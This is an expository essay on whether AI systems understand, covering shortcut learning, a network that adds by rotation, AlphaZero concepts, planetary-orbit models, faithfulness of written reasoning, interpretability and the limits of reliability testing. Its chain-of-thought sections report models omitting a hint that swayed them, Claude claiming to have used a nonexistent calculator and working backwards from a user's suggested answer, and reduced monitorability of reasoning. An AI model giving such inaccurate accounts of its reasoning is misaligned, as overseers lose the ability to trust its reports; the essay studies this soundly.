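On one account, understanding something means having concepts of it, which are mental models that include cause and effect. Such models let people learn from a few examples, work out what would have happened if things had been different, and explain their answers. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of astronomy. Ptolemy described the planets' paths with circles moving on circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples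 and tides.

The best argument for this account is that a system that succeeds without concepts can fail when a question changes slightly. BERT, an early language model, did almost as well as people on a test that asked which of two statements fits an argument. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not be barred from full citizenship for life. The model had to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". But words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When researchers removed these clues, BERT did little better than chance.

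On the rival account, understanding is whatever lets a system predict and act successfully. Critics object that a model can use the word "tickle" without ever having been tickled. Defenders reply that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. People learn this way about many things they can't feel, such as neutrinos. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether a system's correlations should still be called spurious if they let it do everything that human understanding lets people do. They suggest that such a system might have a new form of understanding, and give DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero and protein program AlphaFold as possible examples.

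*Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer don't define understanding or say how to measure it. It proposes a framework in which researchers specify the questions, answers and explanations that count for a given subject. This makes the dispute easier to test, as long as some of the questions are ones that a system relying on shortcuts would get wrong.

### Telling an unfamiliar method from a shortcut

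A method isn't a shortcut just because people don't use it. The rules based on colour codes that some models gave for ConceptARC puzzles were shortcuts because they stopped working when the codes changed. Three properties would distinguish a real but non-human method from a shortcut:

- **New cases:** it works on cases that differ from those in training.
- **Interventions:** it predicts correctly what happens when someone changes part of the situation.
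- **Combination:** it works together with other knowledge to answer questions outside the original task.

Predicting new cases correctly isn't enough, as a barometer shows. A falling needle predicts storms even in towns where nobody has used a barometer before, but someone who knew only that correlation might wrongly expect pushing the needle down to cause a storm. Each of the three properties is a matter of degree, and none requires people to be able to follow the method.

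### Addition by rotation

The clearest example of a non-human method comes from a small network that learned modular addition, which works like a clock. Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. A person would probably add 9 and 5 to get 14, then subtract 12. The network turns each number into a rotation instead. On a clock, where each hour turns the hand by 30°, the method works like this:

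1. Nine hours is a turn of 270°, and five hours is a turn of 150°.
2. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°.
3. A hand at 60° points to 2.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves. If w is the angle for one step, it represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which say how far the tip of the hand is above the centre and to the right of it. It then combines two numbers with the identities

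cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 9, the cosine and sine are 0 and −1. For 5, they are about −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give 0.5 and 0.87, the position of the hand at two o'clock.

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, so a small error could make the network pick one of them instead. The network avoids this by using several hands that turn at different speeds and adding up the scores. If a second hand turns by 150° an hour, the right answer scores 2 in total, and no other number scores more than 1.

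Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The model added pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 on a "clock" with 113 positions. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

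The network used five main rotation speeds. Removing them from its calculations reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the other speeds improved it slightly. This is strong evidence that the network relies on the rotations.

The method works on new cases, since 70% of the pairs were new to the network. It also handles interventions, which in arithmetic are just changes to one of the numbers. But the network only adds, so it has no other knowledge to combine with the method.

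Other networks have learned the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures also used repeating patterns and these identities. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms.

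People don't normally add this way, but anyone who knows school trigonometry can follow the method. A non-human method can therefore be fully understandable. This network was easier to analyze because it was tiny and the researchers could try every possible input. Large language models also seem to add ordinary numbers in unusual ways, but they are much harder to analyze.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

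AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became much stronger than any person. Its knowledge still overlaps with human knowledge. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's internal states.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people did not already have. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector, a list of numbers that specifies a direction in the network's internal states. Their search had four steps.

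1. **Choose positions.** They took chess positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one of them clearly stronger, disagreed about the best move.
2. **Extract concepts.** Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many continuations. The researchers compared the one it preferred with worse ones. At each step t, the network has an internal state z⁺ₜ in the preferred line and z⁻ₜ in a worse one. They looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as practicable, for which v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.
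3. **Test whether they are teachable.** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate a concept and tested it on others. The student had to be one that rarely chose the same moves as the final version beforehand. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
4. **Test whether they are new.** They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. This removed 27.1% of the rest, which left fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

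Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king, so in one line of play it becomes worthwhile for White to sacrifice the queen later. Players already knew about provoking pawn moves, but the link to a long-term queen sacrifice may have been new. The grandmaster solved none of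 the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson, and two of four afterwards.

The gains are less impressive as counts. Each stage had 12 puzzles for three players and 16 for the fourth, and the players solved five, three, two and one more after the lesson than before. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's analysis, and the puzzles after the lesson may have been easier. The players may also have learned to guess AlphaZero's style in general. One player found AlphaZero's move for a concept before the lesson but missed its move in a new puzzle on the same concept afterwards. The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), is more cautious than the preprint and says the results "suggest an improvement".

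The student network improved on positions it had not trained on, so the concepts carry over to new cases. The grandmasters could also combine the concepts with what they already knew, and they explained in their own terms why AlphaZero's plans worked.

The evidence on interventions is incomplete. AlphaZero's search examines what would happen after different moves, but it's unclear whether the network uses the new concept vectors to choose its moves or whether they merely accompany good ones. Schut and colleagues strengthened concept vectors inside the network to see whether its moves changed accordingly, but they tested only concepts that people had already labelled.

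### Patterns people cannot see

Some image-recognition networks rely on patterns that people don't notice. If you change the pixels of a dog photo very slightly in the right way, a network may label it a cat, even though the photo looks the same to you. Researchers first thought this was a flaw in the networks.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave another explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered photos so that a network mislabelled them, then trained a new network only on these photos, using the wrong labels. For example, if the first network classified an altered photo of a dog as a cat, they labelled it "cat". These labels would look wrong to a person, yet the new network recognised unaltered photos far better than chance. The invisible patterns in the altered photos must therefore carry real information about what cats look like in photos.

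These patterns, which the researchers call non-robust features, remain predictive on new photos from a similar source. But they fail the intervention test. Adding the cat pattern to a photo of a dog changes the network's answer without making the animal any more like a cat. The correlation is real, but it is unreliable when someone alters the image.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether such features are real properties that science should study or artefacts of how networks process data. He doesn't think that being inscrutable to people settles the question. An artefact can also become useful once people understand it. For example, the pitch of a siren changes as an ambulance passes, although the siren stays the same. The change would mislead someone about the siren until they understood it, and then they could use it to work out the ambulance's speed.

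AlphaFold is a more successful case. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and AlphaFold predicts the shape into which the chain folds. It did very well in a 2020 contest on proteins whose shapes the organisers had not yet published, so its method works on new cases. Biologists combine its predictions with their own experiments and knowledge. However, AlphaFold only gives them a shape and an estimate of how accurate that shape is. It does not explain why the protein folds that way.

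AlphaFold has a weaker record of predicting what happens when a protein is altered. Changing one amino acid can stop a protein from folding properly, but DeepMind warned in its guidance for AlphaFold 2 that it had not validated the program for predicting the effects of such mutations. AlphaFold may therefore have learned a lot about the shapes of natural proteins without having a general account of what makes them fold.

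### Do large models converge?

If different networks all came to represent the world in the same way, their understanding might be less alien than these examples suggest. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways. They hypothesize that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

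Researchers can compare two models by giving one a set of photos and the other the photos' captions. Each model represents an item as a list of numbers, so researchers can find the items closest to it. For example, one photo might have the caption "a beach at sunset". If the photos closest to it in the first model are the ones whose captions are closest to "a beach at sunset" in the second, the item has the same neighbours in both models.

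In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues tested how much of this agreement could arise by chance. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and report the best match. Larger models have more layers, so they have more chances to score highly by luck. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that Gröger's team estimated the scores expected by chance and corrected for them. After the correction, larger models still agreed more about which items are neighbours, but the trend largely disappeared for measures of overall layout. The distances between neighbours did not show the same agreement either.

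This correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the trend can disappear because of how the correction treats the best match across layers. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus about what the models are converging to.

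Even full agreement between models would not show that they understand the world as people do. Two networks can learn the same shortcut if their training data contain the same misleading pattern. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise objects that similarity between models may partly reflect spurious correlations, and it recommends studying how models use their representations in tasks. Networks can also share a method that people don't use, as when the transformer and the image generator both added by rotation.

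The agreement about neighbours is still evidence that different networks represent the world in partly similar ways. Vision and language models receive very different inputs, so they are unlikely to group the same things together only by accident. But people choose what to photograph and how to caption it, and some of the shared structure may reflect those choices.

### Accurate orbits without gravity

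Agreement between models doesn't show whether any of them has found the causes behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this using planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect), even in systems it had not seen.

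The researchers then asked whether the network could use Newton's law in a new task. The law states that the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They gave the network some of the true forces, trained it further and asked it for the rest. Its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas then looked for the law that best described the predictions, and found a different, nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and didn't depend on distance at all.

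A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, and the network received only positions, which could make the task unfair. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true forces from each test system in the further training. The masses stay the same within a system, so only the distance could change the force. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the network still didn't recover the law. A simple method that received the true positions, speeds and masses led to the right law in all five samples. Its task was much easier, but its success shows that the test can be passed.

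The team found the same pattern with Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's pieces. A transformer's preferred moves were legal 99.9% of the time, but in new tasks it tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. It had learned what it needed to predict legal moves, which is less than the full position of the pieces. In a small test on orbits, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also mostly did badly at filling in missing forces. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so this is weak evidence about whether the models can apply Newton's law.

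In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues attribute part of the failure to how Vafa's team set up the network. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens and had no information at the start of training about which tokens represented nearby positions. Liu and colleagues instead gave their network coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use.

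When the network could see 100 positions, its internal states encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less accurately. When it could see only two, the reverse was true. Newton's laws explain why two are enough. If the time step Δt is short,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. With so little history, the network can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of the orbit, so it has to compute the acceleration.

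This shows that a transformer can represent forces without anyone building the law into it, at least in a simple case where every simulated orbit had the same central mass and the force depended only on the planet's position. The researchers also had to know what to look for. Finding the force in the network's internal states doesn't prove that the network can use it in a new task, which is what Vafa tested.

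The network that fitted ellipses used Kepler's method, which is familiar and sensible. It also made better predictions than the force-based network, because using a long history makes it less sensitive to noise. But if a passing object knocked the planet off course, the ellipse fitted to its old positions would be wrong, while two positions after the collision would be enough to calculate the new path from the forces. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better on such unfamiliar cases, but they did not test this. A test on undisturbed orbits would favour the network that fits ellipses.

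## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

Liu and colleagues found ellipses and forces inside their networks partly because they knew what to look for. Reasoning models seem easier to understand because they write out their reasoning. How much this reasoning reveals about the system depends on its faithfulness, which is how closely it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

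Whether written working is faithful is a separate question from whether it is valid. A pupil might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s. If he writes "I crossed out the 6s", his working is faithful, although the method is bad. If he instead writes 16/64 = (16 × 1)/(16 × 4) = 1/4, every step is valid, but he didn't get the answer that way, and a teacher couldn't tell that from the working alone.

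Researchers test the faithfulness of written reasoning in three main ways. They plant a hint and see whether the model mentions it, which can reveal influences the text omits. They alter or delete steps and see whether the answer changes, which can reveal steps that don't affect the answer. They also compare the text with measurements of the network's internal states, which can reveal false descriptions. Because these tests look for different faults, a text can pass one and fail another.

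### Hints that the answer leaves out

In a typical hint test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a misleading hint, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the model chooses C only when given the hint, the hint probably influenced its answer, and a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applies a test of this kind to 12 reasoning models with open weights. It separates the working, which a model writes first, from the answer it then gives the user. In 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the model, the hint appeared:

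- only in the working in 55.4% of cases
- only in the answer in 0.5%
- in neither in 11.8%
- in both in the remaining 32.3%

The written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only about 33%. This matters because outsiders often can't see the reasoning. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models.

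*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports a worse result from an earlier study. When Chen and colleagues ran hint tests on reasoning models, the rate at which the models revealed the hint was often below 20%, though it was much higher in some settings. The rates in the 2026 study also varied widely with the model and the kind of hint, so no single percentage describes how faithful reasoning models are.

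Mentioning the hint is also a low standard for faithfulness. A model can write that a professor favours C, work through the problem as if this made no difference, and choose C anyway. The 88% is therefore closer to an upper limit on faithfulness in these cases than to an estimate of it. A smaller error runs in the other direction, because a model sometimes switches to the hinted answer by chance, and then there is no influence to mention.

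Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions with a blatantly illogical step that the model did not acknowledge. The researchers then had each model judge its own solutions in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its thinking mode, flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed such an error. The researchers suggest that the strongest models are aware of their logical errors.

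But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions. If it had flagged solutions at random at that rate, it would have caught all 13 only about 1% of the time, so it had some ability to recognise the errors. Its verdict on any one solution is still poor evidence. Also, recognising an error in a later session doesn't show that the model recognised it while writing.

### Steps that make no difference

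Deleting or altering a step tests whether the model uses what it has written. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, did this with small random changes to the numbers in a model's working. They stopped the model after a given step, added the words "The final result is", and measured the probability it gave to the answer it had reached with its full working. They repeated this for four versions of the text:

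| | Step intact | Step altered |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact | A | B |
| Earlier steps altered | C | D |

The score for the step is the average of the two differences:

score = ½(|A − B| + |C − D|)

The first difference shows whether the model depends on the step when the earlier text is intact. The second shows whether the step can steer the model towards its answer when the earlier text is wrong. Suppose the four probabilities are 0.90, 0.88, 0.40 and 0.10. The differences are then 0.02 and 0.30, and the score is their average, 0.16. In this case the model barely depends on the step when the earlier text is intact, but the step helps a lot when that text is wrong.

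Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005, an average change of half a percentage point. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In some decorative steps, the model appeared to check its own work. For example, when the researchers altered the numbers before a correct check, a model could ignore the check and give the wrong answer.

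However, the measure has a weakness. The model must give its final answer immediately after the step, when most of the problem may still be unsolved. An essential early step could score close to zero because the model can't yet guess the answer with or without it. Zhao and colleagues did find that later steps tend to score higher.

They also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and asked for the answer again. Accuracy largely held up, but it fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead. However, the result of a deleted step may still appear in later lines. If a model works out that x = 12 and uses 12 from then on, it no longer needs the calculation. The experiment therefore shows that the model didn't have to reread the low-scoring steps, but not that it could have reached the answer without writing them.

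A further experiment gives better evidence on that point. The researchers trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 worked solutions with the low-scoring half removed. Its accuracy on the competition problems stayed at 88%, while the average length of its working fell from 732 tokens to 488. (The paper reports a 66% reduction, but these counts give about 33%.) So roughly a third of the text was unnecessary for that model on those problems, though the remaining steps may still have helped it reach the answers.

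### Adding 36 and 59

The third test requires a way to see what the network computes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of it, with 30 million features, units that often correspond to something a person can name, such as "ends in 6" or "Texas". They traced how these features influenced each other on a given prompt, then strengthened or suppressed them in the original model to see whether it responded as the trace predicted.

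When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses two main paths in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size of the sum. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and gets something near 92.
2. The other path finds the last digit. It has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives one ending in 5.
3. The model combines the two. The number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92 is 95.

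The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the trace showed no sign of it. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, while its method of adding came from adjustments to its weights that nobody designed.

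Claude gave this explanation after it had answered, so the example covers only explanations given on request, not reasoning written before an answer. If Claude had written out the columns first, it might really have carried the 1. Three other examples test reasoning written before the answer. In one, Claude needed the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it used the square root of 64, and the trace showed that it did.

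In the other two cases, Claude needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. In one, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers found no trace of a calculation. In the other, the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and reported the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, Claude changed its working to reach those instead. On the square-root problem, Claude still reached the right answer when given a wrong suggestion.

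In these examples, the same model produced both faithful and unfaithful written reasoning. We can't tell from them how often each occurs, because the researchers picked prompts on which their method worked.

### Irrelevant traces and rows of dots

If a model can write steps that it doesn't use to reach its answer, the benefit of writing steps might not come from their meaning. Two experiments tested this by training small models from scratch on text that the researchers controlled.

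*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod, Kambhampati and colleagues, 2025) used mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. A standard search algorithm, A*, solves these mazes by repeatedly searching onward from the cell with the smallest g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal, counted along rows and columns and ignoring walls. The researchers had the algorithm print a line whenever it reached or finished with a cell. A program can check every line of this record, or trace, which isn't possible for pages of ordinary prose.

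Models with 0.5 billion weights learned to write a trace and then a path through the maze. They found correct paths more often than models trained on the paths alone, but some of their correct paths came after invalid traces. The researchers then trained other models on examples that paired each maze with a trace from a different maze. These models did about as well as those trained on the right traces, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Further training that rewarded correct paths improved the paths without consistently making the traces more valid.

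The researchers trained a model on irrelevant traces from the beginning, so it had to learn to find the path without any useful information from them. They did not take a finished reasoning model and replace its working with nonsense. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from Kambhampati's group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than what the text means. This fits Kambhampati's view of reasoning as approximate retrieval, and he compares the working to words that people mumble to jog their memory.

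Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, went further and replaced the working with a row of dots, using a model with only 34 million weights. One of its tasks was to decide whether a list of digit pairs contains three pairs whose first digits add up to a multiple of 10 and whose second digits do too. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three pairs qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. The model failed on longer lists when it had to answer at once, but scored 100% when it could write dots first.

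Dots help because the network performs a new set of calculations at every token, whatever the token is. It can add one pair of entries at one dot and a different pair at another, then use all the results in its answer. But the model learned to do this only when its training included worked solutions designed to split into independent parts. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones were not enough. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, much larger models of the time, did no better with dots on ordinary questions.

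Newer large models do answer more accurately with filler text before the answer, without any special training. Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which were not trained as reasoning models, and Kimi K2.5, which was. They prevented K2.5 from writing out its usual reasoning. The table shows the models' accuracy when they answered immediately and when dots, counting or the alphabet came before the answer.

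| Task | Model | Immediate answer | After filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozart's age at death plus 93 | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 39% | 48% |
| Last letter of the capital of Haryana | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| A short chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
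| | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 46% |

(The first three tasks are examples of their type.)

The model uses what it computes at the dots. When the researchers copied DeepSeek V3's internal states at the dots from one set of equations into another, the answer changed in about 35% of cases, and in 6% it became the answer to the set the states came from. A reader would see only dots, but the researchers could often read the calculation from the internal states. Using another AI model to interpret the readings, they recovered the intermediate values in 82–94% of cases. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum of two facts wrong, the readings usually contained both facts but not their total.

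### Problems that need written steps

The figures for immediate answers also support the opposite view, because if a model can solve much harder problems only when it writes, some of the solution must pass through the text. Without writing anything, these large models failed on most sums of two facts and most short chains of equations. Brauer and colleagues cite earlier work by Greenblatt in which Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, answered 18% of questions that required three linked facts, and 34% after 300 counting tokens.

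The structure of the network explains why. At each token, information moves up through the layers. Results from an earlier token are available at later tokens, but only in higher layers. A result that has reached the top layer can return to the bottom layer only if the model writes it down as a token. A dot can't carry the result, because the dot is the same whatever the model has computed.

Pfau and colleagues accept this limit. Dots allow more calculations in parallel, and they seem to let a transformer solve some problems that it can't solve when it answers at once. But those problems all lie within TC⁰, the class that also limits immediate answers. Written steps can take a transformer beyond TC⁰, which no reasonable number of dots can do. So if the usual assumptions about TC⁰ are right, dots can't provide a general method for the equality puzzle, on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did far better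 once it could write out its reasoning.

Brauer and colleagues also found direct evidence by having DeepSeek V3 solve its equations in writing and looking at the same internal readings. Each intermediate value appeared just before the model wrote it down, whereas with dots the values were spread across the row. In this case the text was a fair record of when the model worked out each value. But the examples in the prompt had given the model a fixed format, and free-form working may be less orderly.

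This helps to reconcile the conflicting results. A model can adopt a professor's suggestion, add 36 and 59 or solve many school problems without writing anything, so it doesn't need the text, which can be incomplete or wrong. The same holds for the mazes, where irrelevant traces worked about as well as correct ones. There is less room for such errors and omissions in a long argument where each step depends on the last. Testing a model without written reasoning is therefore a useful first check on how much that reasoning can reveal.

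Even then, the argument shows only that some information passes through the text, not that a reader will recognise it. The training usually rewards only the final answer, so there is little reason to expect the text to be clear. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts this kind of training encourages faithful reasoning.

For many purposes, people may not need full faithfulness. Brauer and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues, who propose that monitorability, or how well people can audit a model by reading what it writes, is more important. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI found in its own tests that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models.

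The argument from layers also depends on the network passing through them only once per token. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Astra uses recurrent depth. If this means that the network repeats some of its layers before it writes a token, it can do more steps of computation in sequence between tokens, and less of the computation for hard problems would have to appear in the text.

### What researchers can read inside a network

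If the text is unreliable, researchers can try to explain what the network computes internally in terms people can understand. This field is called interpretability. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by researchers at Anthropic in July 2026, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an internal state makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

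To build it, the researchers measured how a small change in the state h at one layer alters the network's final state, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂h

Multiplying a state by J estimates where that state would lead in an average context, and the model's last step turns the estimate into a score for each word. The averaging picks out concepts the model could put into words in many contexts, not only those it is about to write.

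For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, the same order in which a person would calculate them.

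On 50 questions with one unspoken middle step, a swap like this changed the answer as intended in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This is stronger evidence than a list of words, because it shows the model uses the concept. A swap may fail because the lens represents the concept imperfectly, so the failures don't show that the concept was absent. Swapping number words, for instance, worked poorly.

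Much of what the model does bypasses these concepts. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" inside the network. When they asked it to name the language, it answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens can therefore reveal some steps in deliberate problem-solving while missing the processes that produce ordinary text.

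The part of the internal state that the lens can express never accounts for more than 10% of the state's variance, a measure of how much it varies from one input to another, but this part can affect behaviour more than that share suggests. In a test on 90 questions, the researchers divided each unspoken concept into the part that the lens can express, typically 10–15% of the concept's variance, and the rest. Swapping the part that the lens can express redirected 61% of the answers, compared with 28% for the rest. The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the network.

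None of these studies measures how much of a large model's behaviour researchers can explain. The closest figure is from Lindsey and colleagues, who estimated in 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on those prompts, it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier tokens, so it could show that Claude worked backwards from the user's suggested answer, but not why Claude relied on the suggestion.

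Nanda and colleagues could explain far more of their modular-addition network, and that kind of understanding can also shorten a proof about a network. But their network had one layer and 12,769 possible inputs. Lindsey and colleagues write that finding no problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku with their methods would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because there would be a significant chance they had missed one.

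## What can testing guarantee about a system whose reasoning is unknown?

A tester who doesn't know how a system works can still give it tasks and count its mistakes. This can produce a statistical guarantee, and the number of tests needed depends on how low a failure rate the tester wants to claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random. The chance that the system passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, the chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make it smaller. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

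For other numbers of tests, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms. This gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without a single complication. A surgeon who has never cut a bile duct in 100 operations can rule out a rate above 3%, but she can't conclude that the rate is zero.

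| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure | Time at one test per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | about 3,000 | about 2 days |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | nearly 6 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 5,700 years |

Running many copies of a system at once shortens the wait, but someone or something still has to grade every answer.

If the system fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so supporting a claim of one failure in a thousand takes about 4,700 tests. The tester has to choose the number of tests in advance. Suppose she plans to stop at 3,000 if there are no failures, and to continue to 4,700 if there is exactly one. Her chance of approving a system whose true failure rate is one in a thousand is then nearly 8% instead of 5%. If the developers repair the fault, they have a new system and must start the count again.

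### Why testing can't show very high reliability

Some systems have to be far more reliable than one failure in a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

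Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so observing one failure would take more than a million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is that low, the test would have to run three times as long without a failure.

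Finding and repairing faults doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Common faults tend to appear first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and its removal helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

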